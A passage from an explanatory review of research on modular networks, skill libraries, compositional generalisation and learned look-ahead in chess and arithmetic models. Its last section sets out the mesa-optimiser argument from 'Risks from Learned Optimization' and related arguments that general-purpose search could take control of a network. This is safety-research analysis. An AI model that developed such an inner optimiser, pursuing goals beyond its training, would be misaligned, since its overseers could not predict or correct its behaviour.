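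- The first advised considering tensor cores only if they preserved FP32 precision. It named three less precise formats to avoid and noted that the agent had not tested any tensor-core version.
- The second advised removing a bottleneck in the ordinary arithmetic while preserving FP32. It also advised keeping the checks at the edges of the matrices unless their sizes divided evenly into blocks.

Merging turned a cautious suggestion into an instruction to use a tensor-core version that met the required "PRECISION contract". The merged skill kept the advice about edges, but it replaced FP32 with a placeholder and omitted the warning that the approach was untested.

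The merging prompt helps explain this mistake, because it instructed the language model to replace specific values that appeared in several skills with symbolic parameters. DreamCoder does the same when it replaces doubling with h, but each DreamCoder program still supplies its own h when it calls map. The merged skill had no such call, so nothing recorded that PRECISION meant FP32. The agent also used this library for only one task, where the required precision never changed, so a more general skill had little benefit.

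Tam and colleagues do not report that this merge caused an error, and the agent's general instructions also required it to preserve precision. The harm was clearer in another case, where an agent had recorded exactly where its code was missing a closing parenthesis. Successive merges turned this into general advice to balance parentheses and check the syntax. When the same error returned at attempt 79, the agent retrieved only the general advice, left the faulty line unchanged and failed again.

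These results concern reuse across attempts at one task. Deletion may work less well in a library that serves many tasks, because a skill could go unused for five attempts only because none of those tasks needed it. Merging could be more valuable there, since general advice has more chances to help.

### What a fair test requires

A fair comparison gives systems with and without a library the same total computation, including the computation used to build the library. If building the library takes as much computation as 1,000 attempts and it later saves half an attempt per task, it reduces total computation only after 2,000 tasks. The version without a library should also keep every other feature, as in the TroVE experiment, which disabled imports but still allowed 15 programs per question.

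Researchers also need to count how many different tasks use each stored procedure. For programs, this count can be more informative than shared activity in a neural network, because two tasks that call the same code perform the same operation. The count is harder to interpret for written advice, since a model may retrieve the advice and ignore it, or follow it differently each time. Even a program that many tasks call may be unnecessary, so ablation is useful too. For example, a model that lost TroVE's test for prime numbers could probably write a new one whenever necessary.

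Finally, the test tasks must be separate from the tasks that produced the library but share some procedures with them. Otherwise, a lack of reuse could mean either that the system failed or that there was nothing to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose building artificial tasks from a known library, so that researchers know in advance which procedures a good system should find. Researchers could also use these tasks to check whether merging had combined procedures that should have stayed separate.

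## Do modules work on combinations and tasks they were not trained on?

Modular networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts after seeing very few examples, but only if the modules are connected in a way that suits the task and training covers the right combinations. Large ordinary networks can also do this, at least in controlled experiments, so engineers don't always have to build modules in. Researchers know much less about whether the modules a network learns for itself are why it generalises.

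### Three tests of generalisation

Suppose a network receives a list of numbers and an instruction such as "double the largest". Each instruction combines an operation with an argument, the number it applies to. Researchers train the network on six of the nine combinations.

| | First number | Largest number | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double it | Train | Train | Test |
| Square it | Train | Test | Train |
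| Add 7 to it | Test | Train | Train |

This gives three different ways to test the network:

- **New inputs:** the network has to double the largest number in a list it has not seen before.
- **New combinations:** the network has to double the last number. It has practised doubling and has practised finding the last number, but never together. For the list 3, 8, 5 the answer is 10.
- **New tasks:** the network has to do something outside the grid, such as cube the first number or subtract the last number from the largest.

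A network that learned six separate procedures could pass the test with new inputs but fail on every new combination, while a network with one part for each operation and one for each argument could pass both tests. If the lists for all nine cells come from the same source, unfamiliar numbers cannot explain a failure on the three test cells.

### The same modules in a different order

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) used a much larger grid. Its networks received an image of five scattered letters and digits and answered questions such as whether an A was to the left of a B. The 36 characters and four spatial relations allow 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each character on the left-hand side of a question had only one partner on the right during training, so the networks trained on 144 questions and were tested on the other 4,896. Every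 version had a million training examples, so the harder versions did not have less data overall.

The modular networks had three modules, one for each word in the question. In the "tree" layout, the modules for A and B processed the image separately, and the module for "left of" combined their results. In the "chain" layout, the module for A processed the image and passed its result to the module for B, which passed its result to the module for "left of".

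The tree answered almost every new question correctly, even in the hardest version. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it learned the task easily when training included every pair. This is probably because the module for B in a chain always works on the output of another character's module. If B appeared only with A in training, its module has received output only from A's module. In the tree, B's module receives the same kind of input whichever character B is paired with.

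Bahdanau and colleagues then had the networks learn some of this structure. In one experiment, a network started with a set probability of using the tree rather than the chain and adjusted that probability during training. In another, the tree was fixed, but the network had to learn which word each module should respond to. The table also includes MAC, a general-purpose network for reasoning about images.

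| Network | Error with 1 partner per character | Error with 18 partners |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layout, tree 90% likely at the start | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Learned layout, tree 50% likely at the start | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Learned layout, tree 10% likely at the start | 31.9% | 4.0% |
| Fixed tree, learned word assignments | 27.2% | 0.2% |
| MAC | 13.7% | 0.5% |

With few combinations in training, the networks often failed to learn a tree, the structure that would have helped them most. This makes sense because with one partner per character, a chain can also fit the training questions, so the loss does little to favor a tree. With just two partners per character, nine out of ten networks with learned word assignments answered almost perfectly.

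The number of separate modules also matters. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) tested networks on a version of this task with only two characters in each image, which makes generalising harder. Networks with a separate middle module for each sub-task did significantly better than networks with one middle module for all sub-tasks. Both kinds shared their first and last stages across all questions, so the better design combined shared stages with a specialised middle stage.

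*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) separates the benefit of having the right modules from the difficulty of learning them. Its tasks are built from known rules, so the researchers could measure whether modules had specialised in different rules and whether the system had collapsed to using only some of its modules. Specialisation improved performance considerably when a task had many rules, but made little difference when it had few. Standard modular systems often performed worse than their architecture allowed. A modular network may therefore do poorly on a task because it has divided the work badly among its modules, even if a better division would help.

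### When can a network recover the right modules?

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, proved that a modular network can recover a set of hidden modules from a limited number of combinations. They used a "teacher" network to generate the tasks and a "student" network to learn them. The teacher has M modules, and each module Θₘ is a table of weights. A task is a list of strengths z₁ to z_M, most of them zero, and the teacher adds up the modules in these proportions:

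W(z) = Σₘ zₘΘₘ.

It then uses the result as the first layer of a small network,

y = a · ψ(W(z)x),

where x is the input, ψ is the activation function and a contains the output weights. The student has the same form. For each task it sees inputs and outputs, but it is not told which modules the teacher used and has to work out its own strengths.

To state the conditions, give each family of training tasks k a list bₖ with a 1 for every module it uses and a 0 for every other module. The main conditions are:

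1. **Compositional support:** every module appears in some training task, so Σₖbₖ has no zero entries.
2. **Connected support:** a chain of task families links any two families, and neighbours in the chain have at least one module in common.
3. **Matching size:** the student has as many modules and hidden units as the teacher.

The proof also assumes unlimited data for each task, inputs that cover the whole input space, and sufficiently varied modules and strengths. Under these assumptions, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly can also fit every other combination of modules. The number of training tasks it needs grows linearly with the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

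However, the student's modules may be mixtures of the teacher's, such as Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂, instead of matching them one by one. Half the sum of these mixtures is Θ₁ and half their difference is Θ₂, so the student can still build any combination. A network can therefore generalise perfectly even if none of its individual modules has a function we would recognise.

### How two groups of modules can fail to fit together

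Schug and colleagues give an example in which the student has seen every module but still fails. There are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The test combines 1 with 6. No training task connects modules 1–3 with modules 4–6, so the student may store the two groups in incompatible ways.

An example with two hidden ReLU units, whose outputs are added together, shows the problem. Suppose the input is 1, all strengths are 1, module 1 has the weights (2, −1), and module 6 has the weights (−3, 4). Adding the modules gives the units −1 and 3 before ReLU. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the correct output is 3.

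Now suppose the student has swapped the two hidden units in all of modules 4, 5 and 6, so it stores module 6 as (4, −3). The swap does not affect the output when the student combines modules 5 and 6, because both modules have the same swap and the order of the units does not affect their sum. But when it combines modules 1 and 6, the units receive 6 and −4, and the output is 6 instead of 3. Adding training tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 would expose the mismatch. The student could then handle modules 1 and 6 together without having trained on that pair.

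The third condition matters because a student with enough spare modules could use a separate one for each training task and learn nothing about what the tasks share. In experiments, a little extra capacity made training easier. But when each task used a module either fully or not at all, recovery became noticeably worse once the student had more than about twice as many modules or eight times as many hidden units as the teacher.

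Schug and colleagues also compared modular students with two less modular methods, ANIL and MAML, on larger teachers and limited data. ANIL learns one set of features for all tasks and a new output layer for each task, while MAML learns starting weights that it then adjusts for each task. Only the modular students did well on new combinations. When the researchers left one module out of training, the modular students did worse than ANIL and MAML on tasks that required it. The modular students did badly when each training task used a single module, because such tasks contain no information about how modules fit together.

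The theorem applies only to a student that already fits the training tasks perfectly, and Schug and colleagues cannot guarantee that gradient descent will find a perfect fit. Their students also did worse on tasks that combined more modules than any training task, so a network may learn to combine two or three parts without learning to combine six.

### Producing modules with noise

Schug and colleagues gave their student networks a modular architecture. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) tests whether a fully connected network can develop modular wiring by itself. The network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different function of one input. Four separate pathways would be enough for this task, but a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and separate them later.

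During training, the researchers added random noise to the activity h of each hidden unit, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. When α was 1 or 2, more active units received more noise, and the network developed four nearly separate pathways. The network did not become modular when α was 0, which gave every unit the same amount of noise.

In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an average error of

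σ² Σⱼ |hⱼ|^α Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ²,

where σ sets the strength of the noise and Wᵢⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to output i. Suppose a linear network has to copy two inputs to two outputs. It could use one hidden unit for each input, or it could use one unit for their sum and another for their difference, both divided by √2. For the inputs (1, 0), the hidden activities are (1, 0) in the first network and (0.71, 0.71) in the second. In both networks, the squared weights leaving each hidden unit add up to 1. With α = 0, the extra error is 2σ² either way. With α = 1, it is σ² for the separate units and 1.41σ² for the mixed ones, so training favours separation.

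This example works because only one input is active at a time. When all the inputs were active, the researchers found modular wiring in networks with a ReLU-like activation function but not in a linear network. They also added the formula to the loss as a penalty, which produced modular wiring without any noise. The penalty worked less well with tanh units, and ordinary weight decay did not produce modules.

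Modules appeared only when the network had enough data, and the amount it needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues suggest that the network has to see enough nearby examples to tell which inputs an output does not depend on. Each extra input multiplies the number of examples needed to cover the input space. The penalty therefore helps a network find a modular solution, but the network still needs a lot of data when there are many inputs.

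### Testing modular wiring on new combinations

Qian and colleagues then tested whether modular wiring helps a network generalise, but they built the wiring by hand instead of using networks that had become modular through noise. The task was to learn the function

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

inside a circle of radius 1. In training, x₁ and x₂ were either both positive or both negative. In the test, one was positive and the other negative.

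The modular network processed x₁ and x₂ in separate blocks before combining the results. A second network was fully connected, and a third had the same narrow middle as the modular one but mixed the inputs in its first layer. The modular network usually did about as well on the test as in training, while the other two did much worse. The modular network's two blocks had learned to square their inputs, apart from a constant and a change of scale, which is the correct way to break down the function. Because the third network did much worse despite its narrow middle, the advantage seems to come from keeping the inputs apart, not from the narrow middle.

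Every value of x₁ and x₂ in the test also appeared in training, but with different partners, so the test covers new combinations, not new values. Qian and colleagues describe the result more strongly, as generalisation far beyond the training data.

The training data also resemble the example with two unconnected groups of modules, because positive values never appear with negative ones. Modular wiring made the right solution more likely, but in two or three of 20 runs the modular network found a wrong solution that fitted the training data equally well. In a simple version of this solution, each block outputs x² for positive values and −x² for negative values, and the last part of the network ignores the sign of the total. This gives the right answer whenever x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. But for (0.5, −0.5), the two blocks' outputs cancel and the network outputs 1 instead of 0.37.

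### Is scale enough?

Other researchers argue that ordinary networks can handle new combinations if they are large enough and train on enough data, but early results were discouraging. *-CFQ* (2020) tested networks that translate questions into database queries and found that new combinations remained difficult at every training set size, although more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes similar tasks on which larger fine-tuned language models did no better than smaller ones, or even worse.

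Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, got much better results from standard multilayer perceptrons with no modules built in. They used the same kind of teacher as Schug and colleagues, but gave the network a description of each task along with the input. The description could be the list of strengths, a sentence, or a set of examples.

As the researchers increased the number of possible tasks and the size of the network, the network became better at tasks it had not been trained on. The number of training tasks it needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, which can grow very quickly. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, but about 906,000 ways to choose six out of 32.

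Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation based on how much capacity memorising requires. A network that memorises every combination needs exponentially growing capacity, but they proved that a standard network can approximate any teacher of this kind with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The more combinations there are, the simpler the general solution becomes compared with memorising. Like the earlier theorem, this shows that a good solution exists but not that training will find it.

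These results seem to conflict with the failure of ANIL and MAML on new combinations, and with the warning about students that are too large, but the experiments differ in ways that probably matter. ANIL and MAML had to infer each task from a limited set of examples, whereas the standard networks usually received an explicit description of the task and kept training on fresh data. The standard networks were also much larger, so the comparison does not show that modular and standard networks do equally well with the same resources.

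### More data or more combinations?

Scale did not remove the need for suitable training data. Redhardt and colleagues found that their networks did badly when a module was missing from training or when two groups of modules never appeared together. They proved that in the second case different teachers can produce exactly the same training data, so no learner can be sure to get the new combinations right. Performance also suffered when some modules appeared only rarely, but not when a few were especially common.

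Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached a similar conclusion about images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* In their experiments, training on more concepts and more combinations improved generalisation, but adding data alone was not enough. Two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

Training on a more varied set of commands can help robots follow new ones. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, training on a third of the possible commands each time. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, they trained on 60 of the 180 commands and succeeded on 85.1% of the rest. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, they trained on 16 of 48 and succeeded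 on only 29% of the rest. They did equally well on the trained commands in both cases. Each verb appeared in about ten training commands in the larger set and four in the smaller one, so the larger set gave the robots more chances to learn what a verb means regardless of the other words.

### Do large networks develop modules of their own?

If a large ordinary network handles new combinations, it may have developed functional modules during training. Redhardt and colleagues looked for signs of this by training a linear decoder to identify which modules a task used from the network's hidden activity. The better the decoder worked, the better the network did on new combinations. This was true even when the network received the list of modules as input, and networks that failed lost that information in later layers. In four image generators, there was a weaker relationship between how well the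 researchers could decode the parts of a prompt and how often the model drew the requested combination.

A decoder shows that the network represents which operations it has to perform, but not that it has a separate part for each one. In our grid, a decoder might read "double" and "last" from a network that uses the same weights for every instruction. The decoding result is also level 1 evidence, because the researchers did not change the activity to see whether the network's behaviour changed.

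### Practising skills together

Language models without built-in modules can also learn to combine familiar skills, but how they practise those skills seems to matter. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to apply 24 invented functions to strings of text. They distinguish skills (the functions) from routing (which earlier results each function receives). For example, the third step might use only the first step's result, or the first and second steps' results joined together.

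The researchers first trained the model on worked solutions with three steps. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each correct final answer, and tested it on new combinations with four steps.

| Training | Accuracy on new four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 4.8% |
| Worked solutions, then practice on single functions | 14.8% |
| Worked solutions, then practice on three-step problems | 42.6% |

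Both kinds of practice lasted 300 training steps, but each three-step problem used three functions instead of one, so part of the gain may come from more practice with each function. Another experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers removed eight functions from the reinforcement-learning problems and then added them back in different ways. Practising these functions alone did not help much with longer problems, but practising them in combination with others did. They found a similar pattern when they removed and restored a way of routing results.

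This fits with other evidence that learning individual modules is not enough to combine them. Schug and colleagues' student networks failed when they were trained on only one module at a time, and Chen and colleagues' adapters could not answer two-step questions until they were trained to pass a result from one step to the next.

Reinforcement learning was also more effective when the worked solutions had already covered all the functions. In a separate experiment, the model solved 55% of new three-step problems when the solutions included every function and 36% when they left out four. On problems it had practised, the scores were almost the same (98% and 96%), so testing without new combinations would have hidden most of the difference.

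Kong and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning breaks the worked solutions down into reusable modules. In their experiments, the model behaved as if it had such modules, but the researchers did not look for them inside the network. The model still failed on more than half of the new four-step problems.

### New tasks

New tasks are harder to test because researchers have to decide how new they should be. A longer chain of familiar functions still combines known parts, but the network may also have to keep track of more results than before. A task with an unfamiliar operation requires at least one new part.

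*Modular meta-learning* (2018) reports that modules learned on earlier tasks can help with new ones when the system searches for a useful way to recombine them. The designers still have to specify which changes to the arrangement the system may try, but this takes only a few lines of code.

Evidence from other kinds of systems is mixed. Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks could learn a new task through a single new input if they had already learned the necessary motifs from earlier tasks. Ostapenko and colleagues' adapter libraries improved results on unseen tasks, but a library built from random groups of tasks gave much of the same benefit.

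### What would show that modules are the cause?

A network might be modular and generalise well without one causing the other, because training on many combinations could produce both independently. To test for a causal link, researchers need to change the modules and keep everything else the same.

Experiments with hand-built networks come closest to testing whether modular structure helps a network handle combinations it was not trained on. Bahdanau and colleagues changed a chain into a tree, and Qian and colleagues separated the inputs of a network that otherwise mixed them. Both kept the task and training data the same, so the wiring must have caused the improvement. But the researchers chose wiring that matched the task, which gave the network information about the answer. The chain also had modules and still failed, so these experiments only show that the right modular structure helps.

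Researchers could first test a network's learned modules by swapping one. Suppose they find the part that doubles numbers in our grid and replace it with a compatible part that triples them. For the list 3, 8, 5, the answer to "double the last", a combination the network never trained on, should change from 10 to 15. The answer to "square the largest" should remain 64. These results would show that the network uses the same doubling part in a new combination, which is level 4 evidence of reuse.

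The swap would not show that the network needed to be modular, since a less modular network might have generalised just as well. To test this, researchers could train many networks on the same six cells with different strengths of Qian and colleagues' penalty, and compare only those that do equally well on these cells. If the more modular networks did better on the other three cells, and networks with ordinary weight decay did not improve in the same way, modularity would be a plausible cause of the improvement. The researchers could then retrain the most modular networks on the same six cells with a penalty that encourages mixing. If the networks still did well on those cells but got worse at the other three, the case for modularity as the cause would be much stronger.

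## Do learned procedures merge into a general problem solver?

Nobody has shown that many learned procedures merge into a single module that can plan for any goal. Some trained networks plan ahead, but the clearest examples plan only for the one game they were trained on. Arithmetic in language models seems to depend on a large set of narrow rules, even late in training.

A general problem solver would be the strongest form of consolidation. An agent in a maze game might learn separate procedures for reaching keys, doors and exits. All three find routes, so they could merge into one route finder that takes the target as an input. If such mergers continued across very different tasks, one module might accept almost any goal and return a plan for it.

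### The argument from varied tasks

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training would produce a mesa-optimiser, their term for a network that itself searches for good actions. Training on tic-tac-toe would not favour such a network, because a few simple rules are enough to play perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for a few simple rules to cover, so a network that searched for a good move in each new position would have an advantage over one that only followed fixed rules.

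They illustrate this with a simple model. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can supply P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits whenever the network runs, and the rest on tuning rules for N kinds of situation. If every kind needs a completely different policy, each one gets

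(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x², so that better search becomes increasingly expensive to build.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits for each, with search | Bits for each, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With one kind of situation, search is almost worthless. With 20 or more, the best choice is to spend everything on search.

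Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. The assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy matters especially here because it rules out reusable rules. If each bit of tuning helped in 20 of the 100 kinds of situation, tuning would be as effective as it is with only five kinds. The best x would then be 2.5, and search would take only about 6 of the 100 bits. Narrow procedures that many tasks can reuse therefore weaken the case for general search.

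Their other argument, about compression, extends the description-length argument for sharing. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a program that can solve any maze. If the pressure towards short solutions were strong enough, training on a single maze could produce a general maze solver.

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why search might not develop. Gradient descent makes small improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may not perform any better than having none. Search also takes time to run, so a limit on running time favours rules worked out in advance. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute for each token. Since 2019, developers have loosened this limit by training language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

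### From one goal to many

Hubinger and colleagues call a whole network a mesa-optimiser if it carries out some kind of optimisation. It does not need a separate module for this or the ability to accept different goals, so a network that only searches for winning chess moves would count.

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, makes the stronger claim that even an agent with one final goal would benefit from general-purpose search, a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. He reasons that planning breaks a problem into smaller ones. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, we might first plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. One route finder that accepts any destination can solve both problems.

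Wentworth argues that general methods can produce the rules of thumb that efficient search relies on. This is his reply to the objection that such rules are usually specialised. For example, the shortest route through a maze would be a straight line if there were no walls, and the length of that line is a useful guide when searching the real maze. He also argues that rules of thumb usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. A busy person can start planning almost anything, from a holiday to a trip to the shops, by looking for a free slot in the calendar.

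Wentworth expects training to find general search because it is compact. A compact solution fixes fewer of a network's weights and leaves the rest free to vary, so more of the possible networks contain it. But this argument is about how common a solution is, and the outcome of the race between pathways depends on how quickly training reaches it. The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to do two additions learned a separate adder for each, although one would have worked for both.

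In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis describes how general-purpose search might take over from narrower procedures. His model starts with an agent that has many simple rules and assumes that training then builds a search process. Training would not discard the rules at that point, because they contain knowledge about what works that the search process cannot read directly. At first, the rules set problems for the search process and sometimes override its answers. Later, the search process infers what the rules achieve, uses this in its plans and controls more of the agent's behaviour.

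The full argument therefore needs six premises:

1. The training tasks are too varied for narrow rules, even reusable ones.
2. Training favours compact solutions, and search is more compact than the rules it would replace.
3. Training can build search through small improvements.
4. The network has enough computation to search when it runs.
5. One search process can serve many kinds of goal.
6. Search gains control of the network's output.

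### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

The opposing view is that a network remains a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that looks general because the rules work well together. The best evidence comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

Researchers found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for nearly all of Llama3-8B's performance on arithmetic. Many of these neurons followed a recognisable pattern. One, for example, was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

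A small set of such rules can identify an exact answer. Suppose that one rule favours results from 150 to 179, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three, so it gets the highest total score. In fact, 34 rules for ranges of 30 numbers, ten for the last digit and three for the remainder would be enough to pick out any whole number from 0 to 1,000. These 47 rules would look like a general method until a problem had an answer outside the ranges. (The rules in Llama3-8B are much less tidy than this, and many of them overlap.)

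Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by ablation. When they removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems those rules covered, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons for several of the rules relevant to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number for irrelevant rules.

The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant rules on average than those it got right, but those rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Some neurons stayed inactive on problems that their rule should have covered. We would not expect this pattern from a model that carried out a reliable algorithm.

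If a general procedure replaced narrow rules during training, we would expect the rules to become less important. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this in copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during its training, starting with the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, about a sixth of the way through. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy they tested. The final set of rules developed gradually, and they found no sign that it had replaced another method or was being replaced by one.

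### What the arithmetic results leave open

These findings are evidence against the idea that training always turns narrow rules into a general algorithm, but they do not rule out reusing a procedure across tasks. Feucht and colleagues moved the result of a sum into a question about months, and their experiment suggests that a model can use the same addition procedure in both tasks. That procedure could itself be a bag of heuristics, with many narrow rules together forming one reusable adder.

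The method may also have shaped the results. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves, and a neuron only had to match a type approximately. Their models read numbers such as 226 as single tokens, and the researchers note that models reading one digit at a time might work differently. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas a model that writes out its working can add long numbers column by column. That is a general method even if the model uses narrow rules for each column.

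The bag-of-heuristics view is impossible to refute in its broadest form, because even an algorithm can consist of simple rules. A processor's adder, for example, carries out an algorithm using logic gates that each follow a trivial rule. The view is testable only if it limits how the rules combine or predicts where they will fail, as Nikankin and colleagues' account does.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

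Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network without built-in search would probably have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program, but they used only the network, which processes a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move.

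"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it chooses the knight's.

Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could search for information about a future move on the square where the piece would land. They found three kinds of evidence:

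- **Patching:** They changed a small detail of the position and copied the network's activity for one square from the changed position into the original. In layer 10, copying the activity for the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) was enough on average to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. No other square had nearly as much effect, apart from the first move's landing square and the square that the researchers had changed.
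- **Ablation:** One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking that single connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles.
- **Decoding:** A simple classifier could identify the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached only 15% with an untrained network.

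Leela's network also seems to reuse some parts for imagined positions. Some of its attention heads each follow the moves of one type of piece, including 22 for knights and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with a longer solution, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for whichever piece would make the third move, but only where they carried information away from that piece's future square. This greatly reduced the network's support for the right first move in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A rook head therefore helps work out what a rook could do from a square it has not reached yet, and probably also has simpler uses in the current position.

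Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network looks further ahead, to the fifth move and, much more weakly, the seventh. The attention head that connects the third move to the first also mattered for these later moves. In puzzles with two good lines of play, interfering with the squares used in one line often made the network choose the other, which is closer to search than following a single line.

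But the network does not seem to use one procedure for every puzzle. The head that connects the third move to the first was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move landed on a different square. Other heads mattered more when all three moves landed on the same square, and in some types of puzzle no single head had a strong effect.

The network's training may also have made look-ahead unusually likely, because the network learned to predict which moves a search program would examine most. Jenner and colleagues also selected puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead, and they do not claim that the network plans in every position.

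### When rules overrule the plan

Leela can find a winning plan and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity after each layer into a choice of move, as if the later layers added nothing. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not.

Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and decoding tests and got results similar to those from solved puzzles, although patching and ablation had somewhat smaller effects. In 97.0% of cases, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning also rated the position after the right move higher.

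The right move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This change would favour sacrifices regardless of how the network found them, so the evidence for look-ahead comes mainly from the other tests. Still, the result shows that a general preference for safety can override a correct plan.

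This resembles the middle stage of Ruthenis's model, in which simple rules can override the output of the search process. Sandmann and colleagues studied a finished network, so their results don't show whether search would gain control with more training.

### A planner for one game

Sandmann and colleagues also cite Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) as evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Sokoban levels have different layouts, so a planner has to work in many situations, but the goal is always the same.

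The same is true of Leela's network. It can plan in positions it has never seen, but its input contains only the position, so we cannot give it another goal, such as losing its queen or trapping a particular bishop. To show that its planner can pursue other goals, researchers would have to find where the network represents the aim of winning, replace it with another aim, and check that the same attention heads then supported a suitable plan. Kobayashi and colleagues came closer to finding a planner with a changeable goal, because switching the navigation code they found could send the ant to a different colour. But those goals were all places in one small world, and each might have had its own procedure.

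### Which premises have support?

The chess results support the premises that gradient descent can find search and that a network can have enough computation to run it. Gradient descent produced some look-ahead in a network with only 15 layers, which shows that learned planning is possible but not that it is common.

Less evidence supports the idea that varied tasks or pressure towards compact solutions will replace narrow rules. Language models train on extremely varied text, but the ones Nikankin and colleagues studied still used narrow rules for arithmetic. Ordinary training also often leaves duplicate procedures in place. The evidence is mixed on whether search comes to control a network's behaviour. Look-ahead determines many of the chess network's moves, but simpler preferences override it in thousands of puzzles.

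The premise that one search process serves many kinds of goal has the least support. Current language models accept almost any kind of goal stated in words and can often produce a workable plan, so a model as a whole may fit Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search. But a model could behave this way by using different procedures for different domains.

Studies of the internals of language models give some support to this second possibility. Kisako and colleagues found that circuits for working out the structure of an expression did poorly on the structure of a sentence. Han and colleagues found that ablating the neurons for one domain of reasoning did little harm to the others. Neither study tested planning directly, and both could have missed a small planning module. Researchers might also fail to recognise one because, as *Searching for Search* argues, the range of possible search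 algorithms is much wider than the familiar examples suggest.
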